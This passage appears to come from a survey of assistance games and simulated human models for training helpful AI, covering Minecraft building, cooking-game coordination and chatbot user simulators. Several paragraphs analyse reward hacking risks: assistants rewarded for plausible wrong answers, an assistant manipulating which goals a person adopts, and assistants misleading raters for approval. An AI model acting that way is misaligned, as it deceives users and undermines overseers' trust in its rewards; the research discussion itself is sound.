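The other six models came from 18 recorded games by five people. In nine games the person built alone, and in the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two could communicate only by watching each other. Laidlaw and colleagues cloned one model from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18, then built a piKL model on each.

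Eighteen games are very little data for a neural network, so the training program created more examples by randomly swapping block types. A recording of a stone house could then also serve as an example of a wooden one.

The main measure of prediction is cross entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the action the person actually took. Lower is better. The table also gives the share of the house that each model completed when building alone:

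| Human model | Cross entropy, people alone | Cross entropy, people with an assistant | Built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Cloned, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Cloned, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
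| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the best cloned model typically gave the person's action a probability of about one in seven, while the PPO model gave it about one in 200,000. The PPO model's predictions were worse than guessing uniformly among the more than 20,000 actions that Laidlaw and colleagues count, which would score about 10. Because the PPO model builds efficiently, it gives almost no probability to the detours, pauses and changes of mind that are common in real games.

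The cloned models predict single actions well but build too slowly, completing 41 per cent of a house in the time that people complete 80 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. The piKL models predict slightly less well but build at close to human speed. The parameter c controls this trade-off, and Laidlaw and colleagues set it to 30. At c = 10, the combined piKL model built 60 per cent of a house in five minutes, faster than people do, but its cross entropy rose to 2.28. Raising c to 50 reduced the cross entropy to 1.91, but the model built only 36 per cent.

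They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight, for 100 games per pair. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. So the model that predicted most accurately was not the best one to train with. One possible reason is that a simulated human who stalls halfway through a house gives the assistant little practice with the second half.

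This is good evidence against training with a purely reward-maximizing human, but weaker evidence about how the assistants would do with strangers, because six of the eight test partners learned from the same five people. The later study with sixteen participants used strangers, but its only AssistanceZero assistant was trained with the combined piKL model, so it does not show how much worse another human model would have been for real users.

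### Why practice with copies of oneself is not enough

The weakness of reward-maximizing partners was already known from a simpler setting. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues used a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked. Both players knew the goal, so the only difficulty was coordination. Agents trained with copies of themselves worked well together but much less well with people. Agents trained with a model cloned from human play did better with people.

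Training with copies causes less trouble in two-player competitive games. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent trained this way can learn to choose each option a third of the time, and nobody can beat that strategy on average. Cooperative games have no such guarantee. Suppose two people walking towards each other must both step to their own left or both to their own right to avoid colliding. An agent trained with copies of itself may always step left and never collide with a copy. If it meets a person who steps right nine times out of ten, it will collide with them that often.

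### Wrong models in the cooking game

Malik and colleagues tested mismatches directly. In a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes, they varied how the simulated human behaved and, separately, which human the assistant had trained for. The human either taught, as in the best pair, or cooked as if alone, and in each case she was either rational or Boltzmann-rational. The table shows how often the pair made the right dish:

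| Human's actual behaviour | Model: rational teacher | Model: noisy teacher | Model: rational solo cook | Model: noisy solo cook | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Rational solo cook | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Noisy solo cook | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

Malik and colleagues emphasize the averages in the last column. Success is above 90 per cent when the human teaches, even if she makes mistakes. It falls to about 70 per cent when a rational human does not teach, and to about 40 per cent when she is also noisy. The human's behaviour changes the average by more than 50 points. The assistant's model, the only one of the two that a designer can choose, changes it by about 10 points, from 66 per cent for the noisy solo model to 77 per cent for the best of the others.

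With a rational solo cook, the assistant that had the right model succeeded 70 per cent of the time, while one that wrongly expected a teacher succeeded 74 per cent of the time. The difference is probably due to chance, because an exact best response cannot do worse on average than another policy. The paper does not report how many games each figure is based on.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan questioned the value of pragmatic assistants, which may be more sensitive to a wrong assumption about whether the person is teaching. The cooking results support this only in part. With a noisy solo cook, an assistant that wrongly expected a rational teacher scored 13 points lower than one with the right model. The opposite mistake could be worse. An assistant that expected a noisy solo cook lost 25 points with a rational teacher, probably because it dismissed her signals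 as possible errors. Expecting a rational solo cook did not lower the score with either teacher.

Malik and colleagues repeated the test with more kinds of noise and with humans who preferred waiting, valuing each wait at an extra 0.25 reward. This bias can make the humans' behavior harder to interpret, because waiting can also be a signal in the game. Teaching still improved success far more than any choice of model did.

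The block-building game further supports the criticism, because the pragmatic assistant there did worse than a non-pragmatic one with people who built as if they were alone. Lazarski and Fisac reply that, whether or not the model is right, a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly to what the person does and so gives her more control. That helps someone who can discover which action produces which response, but not someone who uses the assistant once and never learns this.

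### Simulated users for chatbots

Developers of language-model assistants face the same choice of human model. Chatbots need training in long conversations, and training with people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. The user's intention is hidden from the assistant, and her next message depends on both her and the assistant's reply. The simulator therefore plays the same role as the human model in an assistance POMDP.

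Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. Two other language models, which were given the user's intention, provided the reward by scoring each finished conversation.

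One type of simulator was a language model prompted to play a user. It had three versions: one with a plain prompt, one that began with a real user's first message, and one that received a random personality, such as an impatient one. The other type was the same language model fine-tuned on messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

In the user study, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants. At every turn they saw both replies and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which language models judge the final reply. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one:

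| Simulator used in training | WildBench | User study |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, plain prompt | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real first message | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play, random personality | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The first user-study result has a margin of error of about four points either way, so training with the plain role-player made no detectable difference to people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also won 57.3 per cent of direct comparisons with the role-play assistant. But the study included only the weakest of the three role-players. On WildBench, giving the role-player a random personality closed nearly half of the gap between the plain prompt and fine-tuning, and people might have noticed that improvement too.

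Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to role-players writing clear, cooperative messages and responding predictably, whereas real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. An assistant that practises only with role-players learns to handle a narrow range of conversations. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and close to zero in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

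The assistants' scores with different simulators fit this explanation. The judges used in training gave the untrained assistant 68.5 out of 100 with the plain role-player and 60.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. Training with the role-player raised these scores to 88.5 and 72.9, while training with the fine-tuned simulator raised them to 88.7 and 82.5. A developer who tested the role-play assistant only with the role-player would have seen a gain of 20 points and missed that the gain with the fine-tuned simulator was only 12.

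Using a larger model improved the fine-tuned simulators but did little for role-play. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 per cent of the time on WildBench, so most of the gain came from the step to 32 billion. For role-players with personalities, replacing the original 14-billion-parameter model with newer models of 14 and 32 billion changed the win rate from 61.3 per cent to 60.0 and 63.3. Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from scale here. That may be slightly too strong, because the assistant from the larger new model beat the one from the smaller new model 53.3 per cent of the time in a direct comparison, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Language models judged all of these comparisons, and no people tested the assistants from the larger simulators.

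To apply assistance games to chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues propose building the human model by prompting a language model to act as a person with a task, "possibly" with extra fine-tuning on real conversations. Suh and colleagues' experiment suggests that the fine-tuning is the more important step.

### When the simulated user also gives the reward

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user privately assesses the assistant's last reply before writing its next message. The assessment includes a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note of whether to criticize, praise or do neither. The assistant can then learn from the ratings without a separate judge.

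WildChat does not record what users were thinking, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro infer it from the conversations. It produced 238,636 assessments. Users criticized the assistant in 14 per cent of these turns and praised it in about 1 per cent.

The realism results agree with Suh and colleagues' findings about scale. Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' messages with real ones on ten statistical measures of language, combined into a score where 1 is a perfect match:

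| Parameters | Prompted to play a user | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with private assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 12 billion | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 27 billion | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Larger prompted simulators were less realistic, while larger fine-tuned ones were more realistic. Adding private assessments clearly helped at only one size. It also made the simulators slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuned ones at criticizing when real users did, and the largest simulator with private assessments was worse at this than the prompted model of the same size. The main benefit is the ratings, since Naous and colleagues report that assistants trained on them were competitive with those trained on an external judge's scores, using less than half the computation.

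When the reward comes from the simulated user, the assistant can be rewarded for wrong answers that look right. Naous and colleagues deliberately limit the simulated user's private thoughts to things a user could notice, so such an answer should earn a good rating, which gives the assistant a reason to produce more of them. In the Minecraft game, the reward depends on the true blueprint, so an error in the human model can make the assistant mispredict what the user will do but can't make a wrong block count as right. Laidlaw and colleagues' plan for chatbots also avoids the problem by scoring the result against the task itself, for example with software tests that the simulated user cannot see.

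### People who act sensibly on faulty memories

Someone looking for her phone may search several rooms where it could not be. A Boltzmann model can explain this only as a series of random mistakes. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, suggest instead that she chooses well given what she remembers, but her memory is wrong.

In their model, a person's memories of what she saw and did can change over time, at a rate set by her memory limit. She works out what is probably true from the memories she has now and acts on it. The assistant knows how memory decays in general but not this person's limit, which it infers as she acts:

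1. For each possible limit, sample several versions of what she might now remember.
2. For each version, work out what she would believe and how likely she would then be to do what she just did.
3. Give more weight to the limits and memories that made her action likely.

Exact inference would have to consider every possible sequence of memories, and the number of sequences grows at least exponentially with time. With sampling, the work per step grows only in proportion to the length of the history.

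Zhu and colleagues tested the method in a T-shaped maze, where a simulated person sees an object at the start and has to remember it to choose the correct arm. The method recovered the person's memory limit in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant that knows the limit can give direct advice to someone who forgets a lot and only a reminder to someone who forgets a little. But the simulated people followed the same memory model the assistant used, so the test does not show that real forgetting works this way.

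In general, a designer can make a fixed human model more flexible by specifying a family of possible people and adding the person's type to the hidden state, as De Peuter and Kaski did with users' biases. This makes planning harder, because the assistant must consider every combination of goal and type, and some combinations are difficult to tell apart. For example, a person who opens the cupboard where the cups are may want a cup, or she may want a plate and have forgotten where the plates are. Her next action will often show which is true, since someone who wanted a cup would take one.

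### People who learn how the assistant behaves

A model with memory can also represent a person who reacts to what the assistant has just done. The Minecraft recordings contain some behaviour of this kind, but having a helper seems to have changed people's choices only a little while they built a single house. On the assisted games, the model cloned from other assisted games had a cross entropy of 2.06, against 2.15 for the model cloned from solo games, so it gave people's actual actions only about 9 per cent more probability.

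But those people were reacting to a human helper, so the recordings could not show how they would treat an assistant that did not yet exist. If a player discovers that AssistanceZero removes the whole row when she breaks one block, she may start breaking blocks as a command, and even place a wrong block in order to break it. The human model does not include this habit. As she comes to understand the assistant better, her behaviour becomes less like the recordings the model was trained on.

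Chatbots have the same problem. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic while training changes the assistant, and WildChat shows only how people wrote to earlier models. They fine-tuned a second simulator on conversations from a later period with different assistants. The assistant trained with the first simulator did just as well with the second, scoring 82.8 against 82.5, so people's habits may change slowly enough for a simulator to stay useful for a while. The test cannot show how people would adapt to the newly trained assistant over months of use.

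A developer can collect new recordings and retrain, and Suh and colleagues suggest repeatedly updating the simulator this way. But each new assistant may change people's behaviour again, and nothing guarantees that the process will settle. An assistant can also watch for signs that its human model has failed. Lazarski and Fisac note that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it saw an action that was very unlikely under every goal. This check protects against strange behaviour but not against an ordinary action, such as breaking a block, that has acquired a new meaning.

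In Malik and colleagues' exact method, the human unrealistically knows the assistant's whole plan from the first turn and adapts to it immediately. Real people start out knowing little about an assistant and learn from experience, at different speeds. A model of this learning would have to predict the human's behaviour for every policy the assistant might adopt, which would bring back much of the computation that holding the human model fixed had removed.

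## Goals in natural language and language-model assistants

People who ask a chatbot for help often haven't settled what they want. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, give the example of someone who asks a shopping assistant for cake ingredients. She decides on a vanilla cake for twelve, then adds that it can't contain dairy, and later names the brands she prefers. A conversation like this violates two assumptions of the standard assistance game: that the user's goal is fixed, and that it comes from a set the designer can describe in advance.

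An exact planner stores one probability for each goal. AssistanceZero avoids this by storing a probability for each block type at each location, but goals expressed as sentences have no such grid. They can also overlap. "A vanilla cake" and "a cake without dairy" can both describe what the human wants, so their probabilities don't have to sum to 1. An α-vector is also impossible to write down, because it needs a value for every goal, and its plan needs a branch for every message the human might send. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token messages.

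Changes to the goal cause a separate problem. If the assistant assigns chocolate zero probability and the human then changes her mind, Bayes' rule for a fixed goal keeps that probability at zero. A planner can treat the goal as a hidden state that changes over time, but this requires a probability for every possible change.

### Open-universe assistance games

Ma and colleagues define an open-universe assistance game by replacing the single goal θ with a set of goals whose members and size can change every turn. They adapt the idea from open-universe POMDPs, in which an agent doesn't know in advance how many objects exist. Like the next world state, the next set of goals depends on chance and on what the players do. The reward is the number of current goals that the world satisfies. When the assistant puts the right flour in the basket, it satisfies the flour goal, which then leaves the set.

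If the assistant can influence which goals the human adopts, a planner that maximized this reward would try to talk her into adopting many easily satisfied goals. In the original game the assistant can't gain this way, because nothing it does changes θ. Current methods are too far from an exact solution for this incentive to matter much, but a better solver would need a different reward or a limit on the assistant's influence.

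### How GOOD tracks goals

Ma and colleagues consider exact inference in these games intractable. They offer an approximation called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue) and explicitly make no claim that it is optimal or that it converges. It uses a language model for every step:

1. The model reads the conversation and proposes new candidates. Each candidate is a list of up to eight goals, which can include things the human has not mentioned but would plausibly want.
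2. It removes candidates that have become irrelevant, unreasonable or unsafe.
3. It compares pairs of candidates and judges which better represents what the human wants.
4. An action module receives the likeliest candidates and chooses what to do, such as adding an item to the basket or asking a question.

In the third step, the winner of a comparison gets two points for a win and the loser two points for a loss. If the model finds both candidates equally likely, each gets one point for a win. If it finds both equally unlikely, each gets one point for a loss. GOOD then describes each candidate's underlying win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate. If W and L are the points for wins and losses,

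mean win rate = (W + 1) / (W + L + 2)

GOOD treats a candidate as certain enough to act on if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. A candidate with two wins and no losses in comparisons has a mean of 5/6, or 0.83, and does not qualify. A third win raises the mean to 0.875, and the candidate qualifies. A candidate with one loss needs eight wins to qualify.

A win rate measures how a candidate compares with the others, not the probability that it is right, so a wrong list can win all its comparisons if the other lists are worse. The variance tends to fall as comparisons add up, even if the human has said nothing new. This can be misleading, because repeated comparisons by the same model of the same conversation are not independent evidence.

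Unlike a QMDP assistant, GOOD asks questions, because its action module is instructed to talk to the human about the candidates that are still uncertain. But GOOD doesn't calculate how useful an answer would be, so nothing ensures that it asks the most useful question or stops asking at the right time.

### Shopping, household and coding tests

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household chores in a robot simulator, writing Python functions, and fixing small problems in existing software. A language model played the user. It followed a written profile that the assistant could not see, and was told not to reveal the user's preferences too quickly. One shopper, for example, is allergic to nuts and likes light lemon cakes. The baselines were two simpler assistants that kept no list of goals. One chose its actions from the full conversation and the other from a summary.

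Language models then scored the results against the profiles. For each of the four kinds of task, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both baselines on the final result, at a modestly higher cost per round. This comparison favors GOOD, because it had seven configurations, which used different language models for different steps, while each baseline had only one. The best of seven is more likely to come out ahead by luck. GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, but that measure penalizes any assistant that doesn't display its reasoning about goals, so the baselines were bound to do badly.

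A separate test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included four rewordings of the right answer, pairwise comparison picked one of them every time. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate, or for a probability for each, succeeded 56 to 63 per cent of the time. But when a model generated the candidates itself, pairwise comparison fell to 33 per cent, and the other methods scored between 27 and 37 per cent. A good ranking can't help if the right goal is missing from the list. POMCP fails in the same way when the true goal drops out of its sample.

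To check the model judges, Ma and colleagues asked people to rate some of the shopping baskets and household actions using the same instructions. The scores are percentages of the maximum:

| Task | Assistant | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Full conversation, no goal list | 65 | 76 |
| Shopping | GOOD, pairwise ranking | 75 | 82 |
| Shopping | GOOD, model picks the likeliest list | 77 | 84 |
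| Household | Full conversation, no goal list | 44 | 29 |
| Household | GOOD, pairwise ranking | 63 | 76 |
| Household | GOOD, model picks the likeliest list | 62 | 48 |

People and the model judge both preferred either version of GOOD to the baseline. Ma and colleagues report correlations between people and the model judge of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the household tasks, but each is based on only three averages, so neither is statistically significant. In the household tasks, pairwise ranking led the simpler version by 28 points with the model judge but by less than two points with people. When they rated the conversations instead, people and the model judge ranked the two versions in opposite orders for both kinds of task. The check therefore supports keeping a list of goals, but it doesn't show which way of ranking them is better. The raters also judged conversations with simulated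 users rather than using the assistant themselves.

### A proposal for training language models

GOOD leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the list of goals outside it. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training the language model itself in an assistance game. They outline the idea as future work:

- The actions are messages, which the human and the assistant send in turn until the human ends the conversation.
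- The state consists of all the messages so far.
- The goals are descriptions of tasks, drawn from a large dataset. The simulated user receives one and the assistant does not.
- The human model is a language model that plays a person with that task.
- The reward comes from another language model, which reads the task description and judges whether the conversation completed the task.

They expect this to fix two faults of RLHF, which usually rewards one reply at a time. The first is that rewarding single replies discourages clarifying questions, because a question doesn't complete the task by itself. Suppose a request fits four tasks equally well. An assistant that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If asking one question would raise that to 90 per cent, a reward at the end of the conversation favours asking, even after a small deduction for the extra turn.

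The second fault is that an assistant can earn approval by misleading the person who rates it. A judge that knows the task makes this less rewarding, but the judge is a language model and can also be misled.

Once the designer has fixed the simulated user, this is an assistance POMDP with messages as actions. Laidlaw and colleagues don't say which algorithm should solve it, and AssistanceZero's search would need changes to handle so many possible messages. The experiment by Suh and colleagues is closest to the proposal because it has a hidden intention and judges who know it. Other projects have trained assistants in similar games, but with different rewards and prediction targets.

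### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, train an assistant by simulating what would follow each of its replies. The user has a hidden goal g, such as a particular article she wants to write, and a language model plays her. The reward for a reply m is

MR(m) = E[ task score + engagement score − min(λ × tokens, 1) ]

E is the average over simulated continuations of the conversation. The task score compares the final product with a reference solution for g, another language model gives the engagement score, and the last term penalizes long conversations. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and the amount of computation.

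One example in the paper shows why looking ahead matters. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words, but doesn't say how it should treat punctuation or common words. One reply gives her code that removes both, which she doesn't want, and another asks what she needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the reward with two or three simulated turns was much higher for the question, because her answer led to a correct program.

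These simulations resemble those in POMCP, except that POMCP samples the goal from the assistant's belief, while this training program uses the true goal, which the assistant still can't see. Two users with different goals may open with the same message. The assistant can't tell them apart, so training favours the reply that does best on average across the two. The trained network can therefore respond to uncertainty without computing an explicit belief.

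Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, in several ways. The table compares the version that learned from its own conversations by preferring higher-reward replies with the original model and with one prompted to ask questions:

| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the reference | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
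| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement in document conversations | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The trained assistant did best on every measure. Task performance improved by only a few points, while engagement, which was part of the assistant's reward, rose far more. The assistant also used fewer tokens per conversation in all three kinds of task.

In a study of 201 people writing documents, Wu and colleagues report that users were 17.6 per cent more satisfied with the trained assistant than with the original model and spent 10.4 per cent less time. One complaint was that the trained assistant asked for information the user had already given. Suh and colleagues followed much the same study design but got a worse result with a plain role-playing user. The two projects used different models, rewards and simulated users, so it is not clear which difference mattered.

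### Collaborative Theory of Mind

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, add a prediction of how the user will respond. Their assistant can ask a question, draft an answer or submit its last draft as final. When it drafts, it works through a loop before showing anything to the user:

1. It writes a draft.
2. It predicts what the user would reply.
3. A fixed set of rules classifies the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied.
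4. If the reply is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times.

These predictions are trained on the simulated user's replies. For drafts that the assistant discarded, the training program queries the simulated user afterwards for how she would have replied. The second training signal is a reward for the whole conversation, equal to the task score minus a small penalty for the user's effort. GRPO, the training algorithm, runs several conversations for each task and makes the choices in the higher-reward ones more likely. The effort penalty is at most 0.01, but GRPO measures each reward relative to those of the other conversations for the same task, so if every conversation solves the task, differences in effort determine which ones it favours.

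Zeng and colleagues compared this assistant with an untrained one, one trained by GRPO without the drafting loop, and one that had the loop but no training in prediction:

| Assistant | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| GRPO without the loop | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Loop without prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

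The full method scored highest in all three kinds of task. In coding, its lead over GRPO is smaller than the standard error of either score, which is about three points, so it could be due to chance. The evidence that prediction training helps is more consistent, since it raised the score in all three kinds of task both with and without the effort penalty. With the penalty, it also reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8 per cent in coding and 17 per cent in writing.

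The GRPO assistant without the loop is a useful test of Laidlaw and colleagues' argument, because it was trained with a hidden goal and a reward for the whole conversation. But in coding and writing, it learned to finish after its first program or draft, without using the user's feedback. A reward that favours asking therefore does not guarantee that an assistant will learn to ask well. PPO had a similar problem in the Minecraft game, where the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

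More questions are not always better. The full method almost stopped asking questions in maths and coding tasks, where the opening request left little out, but questions still made up about a third of its actions in writing tasks. When Zeng and colleagues added a bonus that kept questions frequent, scores fell in all three kinds of task.

The main gap in this evidence is that all the users were simulated. The method also predicts only one reply for each draft. If a user is equally likely to find a letter too formal or too casual, the assistant may predict one complaint and revise the letter in the wrong direction. Zeng and colleagues recognize that the assistant should ask the user in such cases, but it doesn't yet use its predictions to decide when to ask.

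### Which parts of the game remain

None of these methods computes a best response, and they keep different parts of the assistance game:

| Part of the game | GOOD | CollabLLM | Collaborative Theory of Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hidden from the assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goals can change | Yes | No | No |
| Trained on reward over many turns | No | Yes, over a few simulated turns | Yes, over the whole conversation |
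| Explicit belief about goals | Ranked lists of goals | None | None, but it predicts replies |

A hidden goal without a reward is not enough to teach an assistant when to ask. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model with full access to a simulated user's goals and beliefs to write replies, then trains a student model to imitate them without seeing those goals and beliefs. On one test, this improved how well three language models followed users' preferences by 27 to 41 percentage points.

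But a teacher that knows the goal does not need to ask about it. If two goals are equally likely and the teacher's replies to them differ, a student that imitates the teacher perfectly will give each reply half the time. The student then behaves like the assistant that draws one goal at random from its belief, which did worse on average than QMDP in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

### Does the trained assistant reason about goals?

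Rohin Shah, who was first author on the 2020 work on assistance POMDPs, thinks assistance games are a good framework but doubts that they would make advanced AI safe if that AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. He sees training as a search for a program that does well on the training task, and the program it finds as the intelligent part of the result. To have the safety properties of an assistance game, that program would itself have to remain uncertain about what people want and learn it by observing them. But training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason about goals at all.

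Suppose the ambiguous requests in the training data are exactly those with fewer than ten words. One program keeps track of the tasks that fit the conversation and asks a clarifying question when the right reply depends on which one the user means. Another asks whenever a request has fewer than ten words. Both earn the same reward in training, but only the first asks about a long, ambiguous request.

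Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with a role-playing user that began with a real person's first message and the other trained with a more realistic simulator. When tested with the role-playing user, they scored almost the same, 86.8 and 87.5 out of 100. When tested with the more realistic simulator, they scored 78.2 and 82.5, and the gap widened as the conversations grew longer.

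Zeng and colleagues' experiment supports another part of the objection. They measured how closely the wording of the assistant's predicted user replies matched that of the actual replies, on a scale from 0 to 100. In coding, the assistant trained to predict replies scored 43.8, while the one trained only on reward scored 12.8, even though it used the same loop. The reward-only assistant's reward rose during training, but it did not learn to predict the user well.

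One answer is to make the training games varied enough that shortcuts fail. If the best reply depends on the goal in many different ways, a program can earn a high reward only by acting as if it had a belief. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that such behaviour can carry over to new tasks. They took an assistant trained only on coding conversations and tested it on questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training, and on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent. The difference between the two rates grew, so the assistant had learned more than a general habit of asking. But a test like this can't show how it would behave in situations unlike those the researchers tried.

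The strongest reply to Shah is to build uncertainty into the system around the learned program instead of relying on the program to represent it. AssistanceZero has a separate output for its beliefs about the house, and its search uses them to choose actions. GOOD keeps its candidate goals as sentences that a person can read and correct. Shah said he would be more hopeful about assistance games if advanced AI relied on explicit planning or search.

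An explicit belief still doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. AssistanceZero did just as well without search during play, so a developer might remove the search to save computation, and would then be relying on a learned program again. Even with search, a neural network produces the beliefs, and they may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. In GOOD, the language model that chooses the actions could ignore the list. But developers can test an explicit belief by comparing the predicted goals with the true ones on new tasks, and by checking whether changing the belief changes what the assistant does.
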